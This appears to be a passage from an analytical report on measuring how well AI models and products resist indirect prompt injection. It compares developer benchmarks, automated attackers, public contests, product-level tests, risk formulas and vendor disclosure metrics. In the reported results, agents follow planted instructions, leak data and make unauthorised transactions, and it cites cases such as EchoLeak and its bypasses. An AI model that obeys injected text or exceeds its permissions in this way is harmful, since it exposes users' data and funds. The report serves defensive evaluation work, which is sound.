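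The attacker's skill can also distort comparisons between models. Deep and colleagues tested three models with no added defence, using each model as both attacker and defender. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, in a response that contained all three secrets. Claude may have taken longer because it was better at defending or because it was worse at attacking. Testing all three models against the same attacker would have separated these explanations.

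Automated attackers have improved quickly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks on other models. The model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues' human testers succeeded everywhere, but the scenarios and the systems under attack were different, so the two results don't conflict. Given the *GPT-Red* result, "resisted human testers" is no longer a strong claim unless the testers were skilled and had plenty of time.

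An adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) introduces a training method meant to make agents resist injections and tests the resulting model with PISmith, an automated attacker that improves by learning which of its attacks do better. PISmith got no useful signal from this model, so it could not improve. The paper rightly leaves these runs out of its results and claims robustness only against fixed attacks, rather than counting the runs as a successful defence against an adaptive attack.

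### Results from developers and competitions

Developers now publish prompt injection results for many new models. The most useful figures compare two models on the same test.

| Test | What the figure counts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average failure rate per query | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
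| Anthropic's adaptive coding attacks | Success rate, with 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |

The OpenAI and Gray Swan results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took the coding results from Anthropic's June card for Fable 5. Only the two figures within a row can be compared, and with some caution, so the table does not show whether Astra or Fable 5 is more resistant.

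All three tests show improvement, but the two tests of Astra differ on how much. Astra failed about 18 times less often than Sol on OpenAI's own test, and about three times less often on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's results count failures over 15 attempts, but that explains little of the difference if the attempts are independent. The formula converts those results to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement.

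A more likely explanation is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to generate the attacks in its own test. A model should do best against the kind of attacker it faced in training. The Gray Swan result is therefore the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

Even that result is limited, because Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed list of 1,810 attacks that people devised in its contests in early 2026, months before Astra's release. The attacks were adaptive when people wrote them, but they were not adapted to Astra, and new attacks aimed at it would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also says that the Astra version had its safeguards enabled but does not say the same of the Sol version, so safeguards may account for part of the gap.

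The Fable 5 figure shows why the unit matters. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time.

One model can also get very different results on different tests from the same developer. On OpenAI's automated test, Sol followed planted instructions 3.77% of the time. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the second test to provoke such failures, so 52% does not estimate how often they happen in ordinary use, and neither does 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s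 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also says that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

Comparisons over several years are harder still, because developers change their tests. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests on which recent models scored almost perfectly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Replacing a test that every model passes is sensible, but older and newer models can then be compared only if the developer also runs the older ones on the new test.

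Newer models have since succeeded all of these, and results for Astra and Fable 5 can't be assumed to hold for them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has its own section on prompt injection in agents. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on adversarial robustness that covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Those results measure a user's own attempts to obtain forbidden content, so they don't show how well the model resists indirect injection.

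Public contests avoid some of these problems because outsiders choose the attacks. The contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covered 13 models and 37 harmful behaviours in its two main rounds. The organisers put the models in a different order for each participant, so that no model received extra attacks because it appeared first. They also turned off extended reasoning for all but three models, to be fair to models that lack it, so a customer who leaves reasoning on may see different results.

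Gray Swan ran its indirect injection contest in late 2025 and had run it at least five times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its partners include the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Results from a shared contest are easier to compare across developers than results from each developer's own tests. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. The ranking is meaningful provided the other models faced the same attacks with similar safeguards.

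### From a model to a product

The software around a model can stop data theft even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. If Microsoft fixed EchoLeak only by changing its link filter and the Teams service, a test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after the fix, even though the theft no longer worked.

The product can also make a resistant model dangerous. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the restricted coding environment, but it often failed when it could operate a whole computer. There, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The safeguards helped, but few companies would accept either rate for an agent with access to payroll.

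OpenAI measured the effect of a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. It put agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often they caused unintended harm. The tests show how a change to the product can affect different models, although they did not focus on prompt injection.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
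|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but made little difference to the data Astra sent out. A buyer therefore can't adjust a model's success rate by a standard amount to account for confirmation steps. The policy is also text that the model reads, so an injection might cause the model to ignore it. An approval step enforced by the surrounding software would be harder to bypass.

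Measuring a product's resistance requires testing the whole product, because multiplying the failure rates of its layers can understate the risk. Suppose that, in separate tests, a filter misses 20% of malicious emails, the model follows the instructions in 5%, and 10% of attempts to send data out succeed. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, but that is right only if emails that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next. An attacker who designs one email to beat every layer, as Aim's researchers did, could succeed far more often.

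Tests of products are less common than tests of models. The Beam report describes a three-week public bug bounty, run by Gray Swan, in which participants attack production "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what the model can do. Several developers are sponsoring it, including Reflection, the company behind Beam. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a real vending machine.

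Varonis, Zenity and others also test whole products in their demonstrations, but they seldom include a success rate. A vendor could measure this rate by repeating each reported attack a few hundred times before fixing the vulnerability. The rate would still go out of date whenever the vendor changed the product.

### A risk estimate

Testing measures one part of the risk. A rough estimate of the whole multiplies four quantities:

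Expected harm per day = documents read per day × share carrying an attack × success rate × harm per success

Suppose a product reads 10 million documents a day, one in a million is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed. The product would face ten attacks a day, and about one every ten days would succeed. If each success costs $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year across all customers. These numbers are invented, and the evidence for the real ones is uneven.

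| Quantity | Best source | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | The vendor's logs | Low for the vendor, high for everyone else |
| Share carrying an attack | Field data from vendors, email filters and web searches | Very high, because detectors raise false alarms and miss careful attacks |
| Success rate | Adaptive tests of the whole product | High, because results for one model can differ more than tenfold between tests |
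| Harm per success | Disclosed cases, and each customer's record of what its assistant can reach | Very high, because it depends on permissions and on what the attacker wants |

Disclosed flaws show which documents an attacker can use and what a successful attack can reach. This helps a company decide which documents to count and what harm to expect, but the company can't get any of the probabilities from disclosed flaws.

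To see how the uncertainty adds up, suppose the hostile share could be ten times higher or lower than one in a million, and the success rate five times higher or lower than 1%. If both turn out to be at their lowest, there is one successful attack every 500 days. If both are at their highest, there are five a day. It is unlikely that both estimates are wrong by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range covers about 90% of the possibilities, the combined 90% range runs from about one success every five or six months to 1.7 a day. (This treats the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.)

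Better testing alone would narrow that range only slightly. Measuring the success rate to within a factor of two would lower the upper limit from 1.7 successes a day to about 1.1. Measuring the hostile share to within a factor of two instead would lower it to about 0.6. Under these assumptions, a vendor that already tests its product would learn more about its risk by searching its logs for real attacks than by testing further.

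The formula also goes wrong if the success rate comes from one kind of attack and the hostile share from another. Testers use strong attacks, but most of the planted text that Google and Unit 42 found was crude. Suppose 99% of the ten daily attacks are crude and succeed 0.01% of the time, while 1% are skilled and succeed 10% of the time. An attack would succeed about every 90 days, and about nine in ten successes would come from skilled attackers. Applying the 10% rate to all ten attacks would predict one success a day. A company should estimate the number of successful crude and skilled attacks separately and add the results.

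An average success rate can also hide how the losses are distributed. If an attacker sends one email to 1,000 assistants that run the same model, the outcomes are linked, because wording that works on one will probably work on many. A 1% success rate could mean that every such campaign makes ten assistants leak data, or that 99 campaigns fail completely and the hundredth makes all 1,000 leak data. Both patterns average ten successes per campaign, but an insurer or regulator would worry much more about the second.

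The inputs also affect one another over time. If attacks on a product start to succeed more often, more criminals will try them, and the hostile share will rise. Last year's share is therefore a poor forecast for a product that has just received new permissions.

### What buyers and regulators could ask for

A buyer needs the vendor's help to calculate most of these quantities. Vendors could publish four figures that would give a much better picture than a count of CVE records, without revealing how any attack works.

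| Figure | What the vendor should report | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate under adaptive attack | The share of scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, on the whole product with default settings | A weak attacker or an easy set of goals produces a low rate |
| Time to fix | The median time from report to protection for customers, and the age of the oldest open report | Leaving out unfixed flaws makes the vendor look faster |
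| Share of fixes later bypassed | The share for which someone achieved the same harm again within a year | A narrow definition of "the same" hides repeats |
| Reports received and rejected | Totals for prompt injection, with the reasons for rejection | A vendor that discourages reports will receive few |

The success rate is the most informative of the four if an outside team does the testing, has a stated number of days and can practise on the product first. The vendor should name the attacker as well as the model, since a result against GPT-Red means something different from one against a fixed list. It should also report the rate with each optional safeguard turned off, so that customers know how much protection they lose by turning it off.

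The share of bypassed fixes needs the most careful definition. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Cato's three ReLeak attacks got data out of Copilot by other routes. They count as bypasses if the term means that a stranger's email can again make Copilot leak a company's files, but not if it means that the old route works again. The broader definition is more useful to customers, who care whether their files leak, not which route the attack takes.

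This figure will be imprecise for most vendors, because they fix few such flaws. If researchers bypassed two of a vendor's ten fixes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. A regulator could collect figures from many vendors to look for industry-wide patterns, but should not rank two vendors on a difference of one or two cases.

Vendors need to publish their median time to fix together with the number of reports they rejected. If a vendor rejects every difficult report as out of scope, it has only easy ones left to fix, and its median time to fix will fall.
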